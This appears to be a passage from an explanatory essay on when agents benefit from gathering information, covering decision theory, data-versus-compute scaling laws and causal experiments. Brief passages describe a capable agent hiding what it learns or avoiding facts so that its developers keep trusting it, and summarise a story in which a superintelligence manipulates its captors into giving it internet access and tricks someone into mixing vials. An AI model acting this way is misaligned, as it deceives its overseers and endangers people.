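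This is an exception to Good's theorem only in a narrow sense. Hiding a version removes information when considered as a single act. But if the human knows that the assistant always hides incompatible versions, the short list gives her more useful information than the full one did. Emmons and colleagues prove that the two players always have a best pair of strategies in which the assistant does not reduce the human's information, given that she knows its strategy. They also prove that the assistant never needs to hide anything for this reason if it can communicate freely with her. They don't expect communication to remove the problem in practice, since messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

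Some of their other cases involve a real loss of information, because the human doesn't respond ideally. In one, she chooses between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant makes one of them look like it has graphics chips. Her choice reveals a preference that the assistant can use in later decisions. In another, she picks one of two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better setting, so she values it at the average, 4. If the probability that she picks an option is proportional to *e* raised to its expected utility, she makes more mistakes when the options are close in expected utility. Her expected payoff is then about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The difference is small, and it depends on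 that formula for human error.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice between five products, where the human and the assistant each knew about different features. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only did harm. As it knew more, hiding more products became worthwhile, but only up to a point, because the human couldn't use what she knew about a hidden product.

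### Agents that do not simply maximize expected utility

Lara Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argued that looking for more evidence can be irrational when the possible gains don't make up for the risk that the evidence will mislead. If the evidence is free, looking for it is never irrational for an agent that satisfies Good's assumptions, but it can be for an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, by Ye, gives an example with two lotteries.

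| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The agent scores a lottery by starting with its worst outcome and adding the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Lottery 1 scores (1/2)² × 1 + (1/6)² × 1, or about 0.278. Lottery 2 scores −1 + (5/6)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 4, or about 0.139. The agent therefore chooses lottery 1.

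Now suppose a free test would reveal whether the world is in state 3. If it is, both lotteries pay nothing. If it isn't, lottery 2 scores 1.22 and lottery 1 scores 1.11, so the agent switches to lottery 2. Taking the test therefore gives the agent the same payoffs as choosing lottery 2 at the start, which it values at only 0.139, so it should refuse the test. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer would choose lottery 2 with or without the test, and has no reason to avoid it. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable on epistemic as well as practical grounds.

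Agents with imprecise probabilities, who use a range of values when their evidence doesn't settle on one, can face the same problem. Pettigrew discusses Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. One bet pays £1 million if a ball drawn from the urn is red or yellow, and another pays the same if it is black or yellow. A cautious agent might compare the bets by their lowest possible chance of winning, and pick the second because its chance is 2/3 and the first's could be as low as 1/3. If the agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow, it switches to the first bet, which still has at least a 1/3 chance, because the second has no chance if there are no black balls. If it learns that the ball is yellow, both bets win. Before the draw, the agent can see that this information would in effect replace the second bet with the first,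 so it would pay not to learn whether the ball is yellow.

Secrecy doesn't always help such agents. In a second game of Liu's, a player who follows this rule does worse with more information even if the opponent doesn't know about it.

Ye has a good reply to these cases. After taking the test, the agent can still choose lottery 1 whatever the result, so its old plan is still available. More evidence therefore never hurts an agent that is certain to follow whichever available plan looked best beforehand, and this holds for most alternatives to expected utility theory. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should stick to such a plan after its preferences have changed. An artificial agent might avoid the question by setting up a program to carry out the plan automatically.

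The same reply works when an agent can't tell exactly what it has learned. Ye describes an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of four positions. From a distance, an observer can rule out only the position opposite the true one. If the hand is at 1, she learns that it is at 4, 1 or 2, but she doesn't realize that this is exactly what she has learned. If she did, she could work out the position. She may bet that the position is odd or that it is even, winning 0.4 if she is right and losing 0.6 if she is wrong. Without looking, she would decline both bets. After looking, she always takes the wrong bet, because it would win at two of the three remaining positions, and she loses 0.6. But the clock is still useful to an observer who knows about this problem. If she planned to bet against her impression, she would expect to win 0.2, even if she misjudged what she had seen one time in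 five.

### Committing before looking

An agent can also gain when others know that it won't react to what they do. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives the example of two firms that make the same product. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus total output. If neither firm sees the other's decision, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first can make 6 units, because the second firm's best response is to make only 3. The price falls to 3, the first firm earns 18 and the second earns 9. The second firm would pay up to 7 to avoid seeing the first firm's output, provided the first firm knew about it. It would do just as well by publicly committing to 4 units before looking.

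Newcomb's problem is a more extreme case. An open box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1 million if a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. An evidential decision theorist treats her choice as evidence about the prediction, so she takes only the closed box and expects $990,000. In the transparent version, she can see into both boxes before choosing. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about their contents, so she takes both whatever she sees. The predictor has probably foreseen this, so before looking she should expect only about $11,000, and she would rather not look. As Pettigrew notes, Brian Skyrms had already shown that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory.

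A causal decision theorist, who considers only what her choice can cause, takes both boxes in either version and loses nothing by looking. An evidential decision theorist could also look safely if she first made a binding commitment to leave the $1,000 behind.

### Goals that favour ignorance

Bostrom points out that the usual proof assumes knowledge has no value or disvalue in itself, whereas an agent's final goals might include not knowing certain facts. For example, someone who wants the end of a detective novel to surprise her is worse off if she reads the last page first, even though doing so takes no extra effort. Similarly, a designer could give an AI system the final goal that nobody, including the system itself, should read patients' private letters.

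Such goals usually concern only a few facts, and an agent may need other facts to pursue them. The reader wants to know which reviews give away the plot, and the AI system has to find out which files contain letters. Even an agent that wanted to know as little as possible might have to learn how to switch off its sensors.

### Which exceptions would be common

Every agent uses resources to gather information, which usually limits how much is worth gathering without reducing it to nothing. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check that there are 32, and then check again. Each check would add less information than the one before, so the agent would stop once it had something better to do, but would otherwise keep checking.

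Strategic reasons are also likely to be common, since people constantly bargain and insure one another, and a capable agent working among them would too. But the farmer and the clerk both do best by learning in secret, so a capable agent in their position may have more reason to hide what it learns than to avoid learning it. If its developers can inspect its memory, it might instead decline facts that would make them lose trust in it. An agent with no serious rivals, which Bostrom calls a singleton, would have much less reason to worry about what others know.

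The other exceptions are probably rarer. Ellsberg found that people often prefer bets with known odds, but it is unclear whether a capable artificial agent would. An agent that did might be able to protect itself by committing to a plan. Reliable predictors of the kind in Newcomb's problem are hard to find. Few goals seem to require ignorance unless someone designs them that way, perhaps to protect privacy.

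These exceptions are consistent with the claim that information is a convergent instrumental goal, because the claim allows for them. Seeking information is better understood as a default that resource demands and strategy can override. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should expect it to seek information when doing so takes few resources and nobody else will react. To predict much more, we would need to know what resources the information takes to get and who will find out that the agent has it.

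## Dividing a budget between observing and thinking

The chess robot in Omohundro's 2013 essay could hire a scout to watch next week's opponent, or rent more processors to search through chess positions. Spending money on the scout would leave less for processors.

Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, each part of a system should make the same marginal contribution to expected utility, so that a little more money would bring the same gain wherever it was spent. If another pound for the scout would win more games than another pound for the processors, the robot should move money to the scout until the two gains match. Omohundro's examples of what the principle covers include hardware for sense organs, storage for memories and effort spent on mathematical theorems.

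Sometimes observing or thinking should get none of the budget. An agent that only has to factor 8,051 has no use for a camera, so it should put its whole budget into computing, and the marginal contributions of observing and computing never become equal.

Equal marginal contributions can even be a sign of a bad division, because information often has increasing returns at first. In the earlier example where an agent had to state a probability for A, a test with accuracy 0.5 + *t* was worth *t*². Suppose that agent has 40 units of money. Each unit spent on the test raises its accuracy by one percentage point, and each unit spent on computing brings in 0.001 from some other task. The agent gets 0.04 if it spends everything on computing and 0.16 if it spends everything on the test. If it spends 5 on the test and 35 on computing, the marginal contributions are equal, but the total is 0.0375,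 the lowest of any division. An agent that started with everything in computing and considered moving one unit at a time would expect to gain 0.0001 and lose 0.001, so it would never buy the test unless it compared whole plans.

### Putting a price on thinking

To use the principle, an agent has to measure observing and thinking on the same scale. The value of information measures observations in expected utility. In 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a matching measure for thinking, the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes it as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs a computation and then continues in the best way, minus the utility lost by computing. The agent should keep thinking while some computation has positive value, and act when none has. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*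 (2018) compares this to Howard's question of how much an agent should pay for outside information, except that Russell and Wefald's measure applies to information from the agent's own thinking.

We can compare a test with a computation by finding how much each raises the expected reward, then subtracting the reward given up to do it. In the guessing game, the 80 per cent test raised the expected reward by 0.20. Suppose the agent also has a coded note that names the true state. Decoding it takes computing but no new observations, and raises the expected reward from 0.6 to 1, a gain of 0.40. If the test and the decoding each reduce the reward by 0.10, the agent should decode the note for a net gain of 0.30, after which the test would add nothing. If decoding reduces the reward by 0.35 instead, the agent should take the test for a net gain of 0.10. Decoding the note after that would add only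 0.20, which is less than the 0.35 given up.

The ideal agent of Good's theorem would understand the note at once, so computation has no value for it. A real agent has to assign probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't done yet and estimate what each calculation is worth, which also takes computing power. Russell and Wefald noted that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, so programs take shortcuts. For example, in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), the agent compares following its current plan with pausing for one step to think, and assumes that it will never pause again.

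Short-sighted rules like this can go wrong, though they have beaten planners that don't consider whether more thinking is worthwhile. If decoding the note takes two stages, each costing 0.05, and the note is unreadable until both are done, an agent that looks only one stage ahead expects a cost and no gain, so it never starts and misses a net gain of 0.30.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) identifies when an agent can simply buy whatever brings the most bits per pound. Expected information gain equals the one-step value of computation if the agent has to state a probability and loses the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. With other payoffs the two can differ, as they did for the 55 per cent test, which carried some information but was worth nothing.

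### A model with samples and compute

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An agent wants to estimate some quantity. It buys *n* samples at a price of 4 each and *m* units of compute at a price of 1 each, from a budget of 210, and its error is

error = 100/*n* + 1/*m*

The term 100/*n* is the error from having too few facts. It falls at the same rate as the squared error in estimating the bent coin's bias. The term 1/*m* is the error from analysing those facts too crudely.

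An extra sample reduces the error by about 100/*n*², or 25/*n*² per pound. Extra compute reduces it by about 1/*m*² per pound. These are equal when *n* = 5*m*, which gives *n* = 50 and *m* = 10 under the budget. The error is then 2 + 0.1 = 2.1, and another pound would reduce it by about 0.01 whether the agent spent it on samples or on compute.

Giving the agent unlimited compute but no more samples would reduce the error only from 2.1 to 2.0. Doubling its samples instead would reduce the error to 1.1.

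The agent's starting point also matters. An agent that began with 10 samples and 170 units of compute, which would cost the same 210 pounds, would have an error of about 10. Another pound would reduce this error by about 0.25 if spent on samples and by about 0.00003 if spent on compute. The agent would seem very eager for data only because it started with so little.

The best division also changes with prices. If *a* and *b* are the numerators of the two terms, and *p* and *q* are the prices of a sample and a unit of compute, the best share of the budget to spend on samples is √(*ap*)/(√(*ap*) + √(*bq*)).

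| Prices | Samples | Units of compute | Error | Share spent on samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 | 10 | 2.1 | 95.2% |
| Compute 100 times cheaper | 52 | 104 | 1.92 | 99.5% |
| Samples 100 times cheaper | 3,500 | 70 | 0.043 | 66.7% |

When compute becomes 100 times cheaper, the agent buys about ten times as much, so it spends about a tenth as much on compute as before and puts the savings into samples. This doesn't help much, because even if compute were free, a budget of 210 would buy only 52.5 samples, and the error would be 1.9.

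The high share for samples depends on the numerators. If they were 0.01 and 100, as they might be in a problem more like factoring, the agent would spend only 2 per cent of its budget on samples. That share would still rise to 17 per cent if compute became 100 times cheaper. The rise follows from the assumption that the two errors add up, which means that compute can reduce only its own term and can't replace a missing sample.

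If computation can substitute for observation, the result may reverse. Suppose the agent has a simulator that uses ten units of compute to produce a sample as good as a real one. At the original prices, a simulated sample costs 10 and a real one costs 4, so the agent buys only real samples. When compute becomes 100 times cheaper, a simulated sample costs 0.10, and the agent buys only simulated ones. In an intermediate case, where the error is proportional to 1/(*nm*), the agent would spend half its budget on observation and half on computation, whatever the prices.

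The model also assumes that samples are independent and unlimited. An agent that had already bought every useful sample, or could get only near copies of those it had, would spend the rest of its money on compute.

### Data and compute in language models

Companies that train AI models face a choice of this kind. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, studied how to divide a budget between new training data and the computing needed to learn from it. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, from the resources that went into training it. Theirs is

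loss = *E* + (*L*<sub>0</sub> − *E*) × *h*/(1 + *h*), where *h* = *a*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *b*/*T*<sup>β</sup> + *cN*<sup>γ</sup>/*D*<sup>δ</sup>

Here *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model. *D* is the number of different training examples, and *T* is the number the model processes in training, counting repeats. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The three terms of *h* represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and a model so large for its data that it memorizes examples instead of learning general patterns. The amount of computing is roughly proportional to *N* × *T*. More computing can shrink the first two terms, but the third shrinks only with more data or a smaller model.

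A budget is best divided when another dollar reduces the loss equally whether it is spent on a larger model, longer training or more data. This is Omohundro's principle applied to spending. In an illustrative calculation, Bryant and Liu kept the budget fixed and made data 1,000 times more expensive relative to computing, roughly the difference between text from the web and labels from experts. The share of the budget spent on data rose from 12 to 86 per cent, but the amount of data fell by a factor of more than 100. The number of passes through the data rose from about three to about 1,250, and the loss rose from 2.14 to 2.66.

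This agrees with the sampling model, in which the more expensive input takes a larger share of the budget. Bryant and Liu's formula predicted unseen training runs better than competing formulas in 16 of 18 comparisons, but for this calculation they chose the constants in the memorization term so that the term would matter. The figures of 12 and 86 per cent therefore illustrate the direction of the effect and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

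Training a model on the same data again uses computation in place of new data. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the first repeat is worth almost as much as fresh data, but later repeats are worth less and less, until they add essentially nothing or even do harm.

How far computing can replace data depends on the training method. The amount of computing used to train language models grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how best to train on a fixed amount of text if computing were unlimited. They used 200 million tokens (words or parts of words). With standard methods, repeating the text too many times or adding too many parameters eventually made the model worse. They then discouraged memorization by penalizing large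 parameter values up to 30 times as strongly as usual. With this change, the loss fell steadily as the model grew, following the formula 3.43 + 0.05/*N*<sup>1.02</sup>, where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives a loss of about 3.47 for their largest model, which had 1.4 billion parameters, and an infinitely large model would lower that by only about another 0.04.

Kim and colleagues got below that limit without more data by training several models of 300 million parameters separately and averaging their predictions. As the number of models grew, the loss approached 3.34, or 3.27 with further tuning. They estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination of larger models and averaging.

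In the sampling model, this would be like reducing the 100 in 100/*n* to about 19. The model treats that number as fixed, but better methods can evidently lower it, so some of what looks like a shortage of facts is a failure to use them. Each method still had its own floor, which more data lowered. The experiments also measured how well the models predict more text of the same kind, which is a favourable case for replacing data with computing. They didn't measure how much computing could make up for a fact that nobody had written down.

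### What thinking cannot add

Information theory puts a limit on all such replacements. The mutual information between two variables is the average number of bits that learning one of them reveals about the other. Suppose a state of the world *S* affects some evidence *E*, and an agent computes a result *R* from the evidence alone. The data-processing inequality is

I(*S*; *R*) ≤ I(*S*; *E*)

Analysing evidence can't produce more information about the world than the evidence contained. For example, suppose the coin in the box lands heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time, and the two are equally likely. One toss provides about 0.12 bits of information about which is true, and an agent will have at most that much however long it analyses the toss. In Blackwell's terms, the result of any analysis is a garbling of the original evidence, so no analysis can make the evidence more useful to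 an agent with unlimited computing power, whatever its goal.

The game program AlphaZero, which seems to be a counterexample, could learn without human games because the rules already determined which moves were good. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes, it started with the rules and used computing to find those moves, playing against itself until it was better than any human. Simulated data can similarly help a learner with limited computing by making the consequences of a known rule easier to learn, but they can't show whether the rule is true of the world. To simulate the bent coin, for example, someone has to specify how often it lands heads.

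The inequality limits what an agent can learn from its prior knowledge and new evidence taken together. A doctor learns more than a passer-by from the same rash because she can also draw on years of earlier observations, her own and other people's.

A similar limit applies to action. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, considered a controller that tries to bring a system from an uncertain state into a predictable one. They measured its success by the reduction in the system's entropy, or uncertainty. A controller that acts without looking at the system can achieve at most some reduction Δ*H*<sub>open</sub>. If it looks first, it can achieve a reduction Δ*H*<sub>closed</sub>, where

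Δ*H*<sub>closed</sub> ≤ Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> + I(*X*; *C*)

*X* is the initial state of the system and *C* is the state of the controller when it acts, so I(*X*; *C*) is how much the controller has learned about the system. Each bit it learns can remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Their simplest example works like a lamp with a single button that switches it between on and off. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, which is one bit of uncertainty, and someone wants to make sure it is off. If she can't see the lamp, pressing the button doesn't make it any more likely to be off. If she can see it, she has one bit of information and can turn it off for certain. With a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, she gets about 0.53 bits of information and leaves the lamp off 90 per cent of the time, which removes exactly that much uncertainty.

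If the lamp had a separate off button, she could press that without looking. The better an agent's actuators are at forcing things into one state, the less it needs sensors. An agent may also need to keep observing. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow. If they double at every step whatever the agent does, it has to gather at least one new bit of information per step to stop them growing, so it couldn't control the system by studying it once and then thinking hard.

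The inequality is often loose. Touchette and Lloyd explain in a later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, that Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> has to be the best reduction possible from any initial probabilities, not just the actual ones. A controller that has observed the system acts on its posterior, and an action may work much better from there than from the original probabilities. Low entropy also isn't the same as success, since a lamp has zero entropy whether it is certainly on or certainly off. And the limit concerns the number of bits, not how useful they are, so a six-digit code counts as only about 20 bits even if it opens a bank vault.

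### Three frames of a falling apple

These limits don't settle how much a very capable thinker could learn from very little evidence. The best-known argument that it could learn an enormous amount is *That Alien Message*, a short story with commentary that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2008.

In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After about seven weeks, the message stops at 4,194,304 bits. People work out that it is a kind of picture and spend ten years studying it. Two theories survive, one based on objects in a five-dimensional space and the other on a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules. Then a second picture begins, and its first 128 bits rule out the leading versions of the automaton theory. By the fifth picture, people can predict almost exactly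 what they will receive. The senders are rather slow-witted beings in another universe who are running ours as a simulation.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information from his senses. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though this would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's theory. He adds that the superintelligence might guess general relativity from a single frame if it showed a bent blade of grass.

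He accepts that an agent can't expect one bit to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that it learns nothing about a quantity from an unrelated bit. But he argues that this limit is far above anything people achieve. His standard is Solomonoff induction, an ideal procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and updates all of them on the evidence. It would need infinite computing power.

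In 2023 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, replied at length. He takes the claim to mean that a superintelligence would think Newton's theory very likely after three frames, and general relativity fairly likely after one frame each of the apple and the grass. He agrees that the first few images would rule out a vast number of possible worlds and might well reveal that objects move in three dimensions. But he argues that the gains shrink quickly, because each frame is nearly the same as the one before. An agent that has worked out the apple's acceleration from 20 frames learns very little from the twenty-first.

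His main objection is that many laws fit the frames. The apple may speed up steadily as it falls because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, because objects simply accelerate unless something stops them, or because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by masses attracting each other, the agent would have to suppose that an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple is out of view. Even then, it couldn't tell whether the attraction weakens with the square of the distance, with the cube, or not at all.

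The picture doesn't show the quantities that would decide between these laws. If two 100-gram apples fell side by side half a metre apart, gravity would move each of them about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. A light breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. Astronomers found the evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton by measuring a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit over many years and by photographing a slight bending of starlight near the Sun during an eclipse. At the end of his essay, titotal reveals that the apple and the grass he showed his readers were computer graphics, and that the software that made them included neither theory of gravity.

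One reply to titotal is that he attacks a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made, since Yudkowsky wrote that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, not that it would believe it. titotal acknowledges this reading, which is fair, but answers that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations, and that what matters is whether the agent could use its knowledge to achieve anything. But a hypothesis can be useful before an agent believes it. Unlike the monkey, an agent that had thought of general relativity would know that Mercury's orbit was worth measuring.

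Another reply concerns the agent's prior beliefs. Some defenders of the claim estimate that a program for general relativity would need only a few thousand bits, while a few frames of video contain millions. They also think the theory may be about as simple as Newton's to anyone who knows curved spaces well. Sceptics respond that the agent would also have to infer the camera, the planet and the apple tree, which take many more bits to describe than the laws of physics. A law of constant downward acceleration is simpler than either theory and fits the frames equally well.

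The number of bits in the video is also a poor guide to how much it reveals about gravity. Evidence can change the relative probability of two theories only where they predict different things. For an apple falling one metre, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by about a billionth of a metre at most, while one pixel might cover a millimetre. The frames therefore barely change the odds between the two theories. If the superintelligence takes general relativity seriously at the third frame, this is almost entirely because of its prior beliefs and computing power. One of Einstein's starting points was that someone inside a closed spaceship can't distinguish steady acceleration from gravity. A brilliant thinker might therefore get from the falling apple to his theory, but the apple couldn't confirm it, because it would fall the same way in an accelerating spaceship.

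Some defenders argue instead that an agent with more data, such as a few minutes of varied video or a stream that included the night sky, could work out Newton's laws and perhaps relativity. This is much more plausible, at least for Newton, because a few years of night-sky video would show the planets moving, which is the kind of evidence that led him to the inverse-square law. But this reply gives the agent a better observation channel, so it hardly shows that thinking can do without one. The agent still depends on the camera happening to record the deciding facts, and an ordinary webcam would miss many of them because it reduces all light to three colour values.

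*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist, takes a third position, that both sides overlook how much computation thinking takes. It distinguishes between the most that anyone could infer from some data and what a real system could work out. If you know only that someone has three siblings, including a brother and a sister, no intelligence can tell you the sex of the third, because you don't have the facts to determine it. A map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through several hundred cities, but finding it by trying every route would take longer than the age of the universe. The author doubts that any system could extract the law of gravity from three frames, even if the frames did determine it. An agent might manage it with the right assumptions built in, but somebody would have had to learn those assumptions first.

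An AI system trained on physics textbooks could name general relativity without seeing an apple, but it would be relying on stored data, including astronomers' records of Mercury, rather than deriving physics from three frames. Yudkowsky and titotal agree that evidence limits what anyone can know and that people use their evidence inefficiently. They disagree about how much knowledge a thinker could bring to the frames without having learned it from other observations, and about whether thinking of a theory counts as discovering it. On the question of what an agent could reliably act on, titotal has the better case. An agent can list possible laws and work out what each one predicts just by thinking, but to choose between them it needs an observation for which their predictions differ.

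The story fits this fairly well. Its brilliant humans think about the first picture for ten years, and then two minutes of new data settle questions they still couldn't answer. Even with all the time to think that they could want, they seek more data and a way to run experiments when they finally get the chance to act. They persuade the aliens to give them internet access, read the aliens' physics papers, send instructions to laboratories, and trick someone into mixing the contents of some vials.

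More frames of the same apple would not have helped titotal's superintelligence much either. When Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, he used lead balls weighing about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance, enclosed to keep out draughts. As titotal notes, an experiment like that has to be done deliberately.

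## Acting in order to learn: interventions and the design of experiments

Cavendish moved his heavy lead balls from one side of the balance to the other and watched which way its arm turned. An agent with only a camera has to wait for a useful arrangement to occur by itself, and it cannot answer some questions however long it waits.

Suppose an agent wants to reduce inflammation in a colony of mice. Half the mice carry a certain gut bacterium, half have inflammation, and 80 per cent have either both or neither. The bacterium may cause the inflammation, the inflammation may make the gut a better home for the bacterium, or a fatty diet may lead to both. All three explanations fit the figures exactly, so the agent has to interfere with the mice to choose between them, and a bigger colony or a sharper camera would not help.

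| Explanation | Inflamed, among mice that already carry the bacterium | Inflamed, after the agent gives every mouse the bacterium | Carrying the bacterium, after the agent inflames every mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bacterium causes inflammation | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Inflammation favours the bacterium | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Diet leads to both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

If the agent gives every mouse the bacterium and 80 per cent turn out inflamed, the bacterium is a cause. If only 50 per cent do, the agent can inflame another group of mice and count how many carry the bacterium.

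If the bacterium causes the inflammation, an antibiotic that cleared the bacterium from every mouse would cut the share of inflamed mice from 50 to 20 per cent; if not, it would do nothing. But an agent that only had to predict which mice are inflamed could check for the bacterium and be right 80 per cent of the time, whichever explanation is true. It needs the experiment only if it plans to intervene or someone else might.

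### What watching leaves open

The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates questions about seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns the share of mice that are inflamed among those that happen to carry the bacterium, P(inflammation | bacterium), while doing concerns the share that are inflamed after someone has given them the bacterium, P(inflammation | do(bacterium)).

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020) that observations alone almost never determine the effects of every intervention. They describe a system by a set of equations, each of which determines one variable's value from its causes and from unobserved background factors. For almost every such system, there is another that would produce exactly the same observations but respond differently to some intervention. "Almost every" here means that the exceptions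 have measure zero, like the chance of hitting one exact point with a dart. Ibeling and Icard reached a similar conclusion in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), using a different definition of rarity.

As with the coin in the closed box, neither more computing power nor more facts of the same kind overcomes this limit. Bareinboim and colleagues note that their hierarchy is independent of the hierarchies computer scientists use to classify problems by the time or memory needed to solve them.

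With the help of assumptions, an agent can sometimes predict the effect of an intervention from observations alone. If it already knew that inflammation never affects the bacterium and that nothing affects both, it could conclude from the 80 per cent figure that giving mice the bacterium would inflame 80 per cent of them. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto for this need for causal assumptions is "no causes in, no causes out". Somebody must have learned the assumptions from earlier interventions or guessed them. Timing can replace some of them. If a camera always showed the bacterium arriving before the inflammation, the agent could rule out inflammation as the bacterium's cause. But a fatty diet could still cause both, bringing the bacterium on Monday and the inflammation on Thursday.

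Experiments have a similar limitation. Suppose half of the people who take aspirin lose their headache within an hour, and so do half of those who take nothing. The aspirin may do nothing, or it may cure everyone whose headache would have lasted and prolong everyone else's. A trial that gives each person either aspirin or nothing produces the same figures in both cases, so it can't show whether aspirin stopped a particular person's headache. An agent rarely needs to know this to choose its next action, though it might if it had to assign blame.

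### How many interventions are enough

Real systems have many more than two variables. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) worked out how many experiments would identify every causal link among *N* variables. An experiment here means randomising some or none of the variables, with enough trials to reveal exactly which variables depend on which. Eberhardt and his colleagues assume no hidden common causes, feedback loops or sampling bias.

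An experiment gives different information about a pair of variables depending on which of them the experimenter randomises. Randomising only one shows whether it directly affects the other, but cuts off any influence in the opposite direction. Randomising neither shows whether the two are linked, but in the worst case not which way the link runs. Randomising both shows nothing about the link. To be sure of finding out how the two are related, the experimenter therefore needs two experiments, which either randomise each variable in turn without the other, or randomise one variable in the first and neither in the second.

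An experimenter who can randomise only one variable at a time may need *N* − 1 experiments, or seven for eight variables. One who can randomise several at once can number the eight variables in binary, from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second uses the second digit, and the third uses the third. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomises exactly one of the two. All three experiments randomise variable 111, which cuts off whatever normally affects it, so the experimenter adds a fourth experiment that involves only observation.

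An agent that can randomise any number of *N* variables at once needs at most log<sub>2</sub>(*N*) + 1 experiments, rounded down, and in the worst case it needs that many. For 1,024 variables that is 11 experiments, compared with 1,023 if the agent can change only one variable at a time. Better actuators can therefore greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. With 64 variables, the worst case is 63 experiments for an agent that can randomise one at a time, 19 for one that can randomise eight, and 7 for one with no limit.

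These are worst cases, in which every variable is linked to every other. With fewer links, observation alone may reveal the direction of some of them. If two variables are unrelated until the agent takes account of a third, the third is probably their common effect. For example, burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated until the agent takes account of whether the alarm rang. Hidden causes increase the number of interventions needed. If the agent could have ruled out the mice's diet and anything else that affects both variables, it would have needed only one intervention.

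### Agents that cope with changed conditions

Someone else may intervene in the environment before the agent acts. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that performs well under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment. In their setup, the agent knows what has changed but gets no practice under the new conditions.

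Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether an unseen mouse is inflamed. With probability *q* someone has given the mouse the bacterium, and otherwise someone has cured it of any inflammation. If a fraction *x* of mice are inflamed after getting the bacterium, the agent should bet on inflammation when *qx* is more than one half. An agent that changes its bet at *q* = 0.625 is therefore acting as if *x* were 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If the bacterium were not a cause, *x* would be 0.5, and the agent would never have a reason to bet on inflammation.

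With enough such switching points, one can reconstruct the causal links and the probabilities for everything that affects the agent's utility. This works for almost all decision problems in which the best choice depends on the environment. If the agent performs slightly below the optimum, the reconstruction has a small error that grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to make nearly optimal decisions after an intervention.

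They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. She has to judge who is most at risk, but she can't practise by making random decisions and seeing who gets worse. To judge risk well after many different treatments, she must know roughly how each one affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

The proof covers only decisions that don't themselves affect the environment, such as a diagnosis, though the result is expected to extend to others. The theorem also doesn't explain how the agent got its causal model. Rewarding an agent for coping with change gives it a reason to learn one, but it still can't learn a model that its data do not identify. It could run its own experiments or read about other people's. If it knows that somebody changed one of the variables in some setting, it can use data from that setting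 in much the same way. An agent with a medical library already has the results of thousands of interventions, so a laboratory would help it most when nobody has yet tried the intervention it wants to know about.

A later theorem covers agents whose actions do change their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can achieve goals made up of as many as *n* steps in sequence, with a failure rate of at most δ compared with the best possible agent. By offering it choices between two such goals, an observer can estimate the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

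√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

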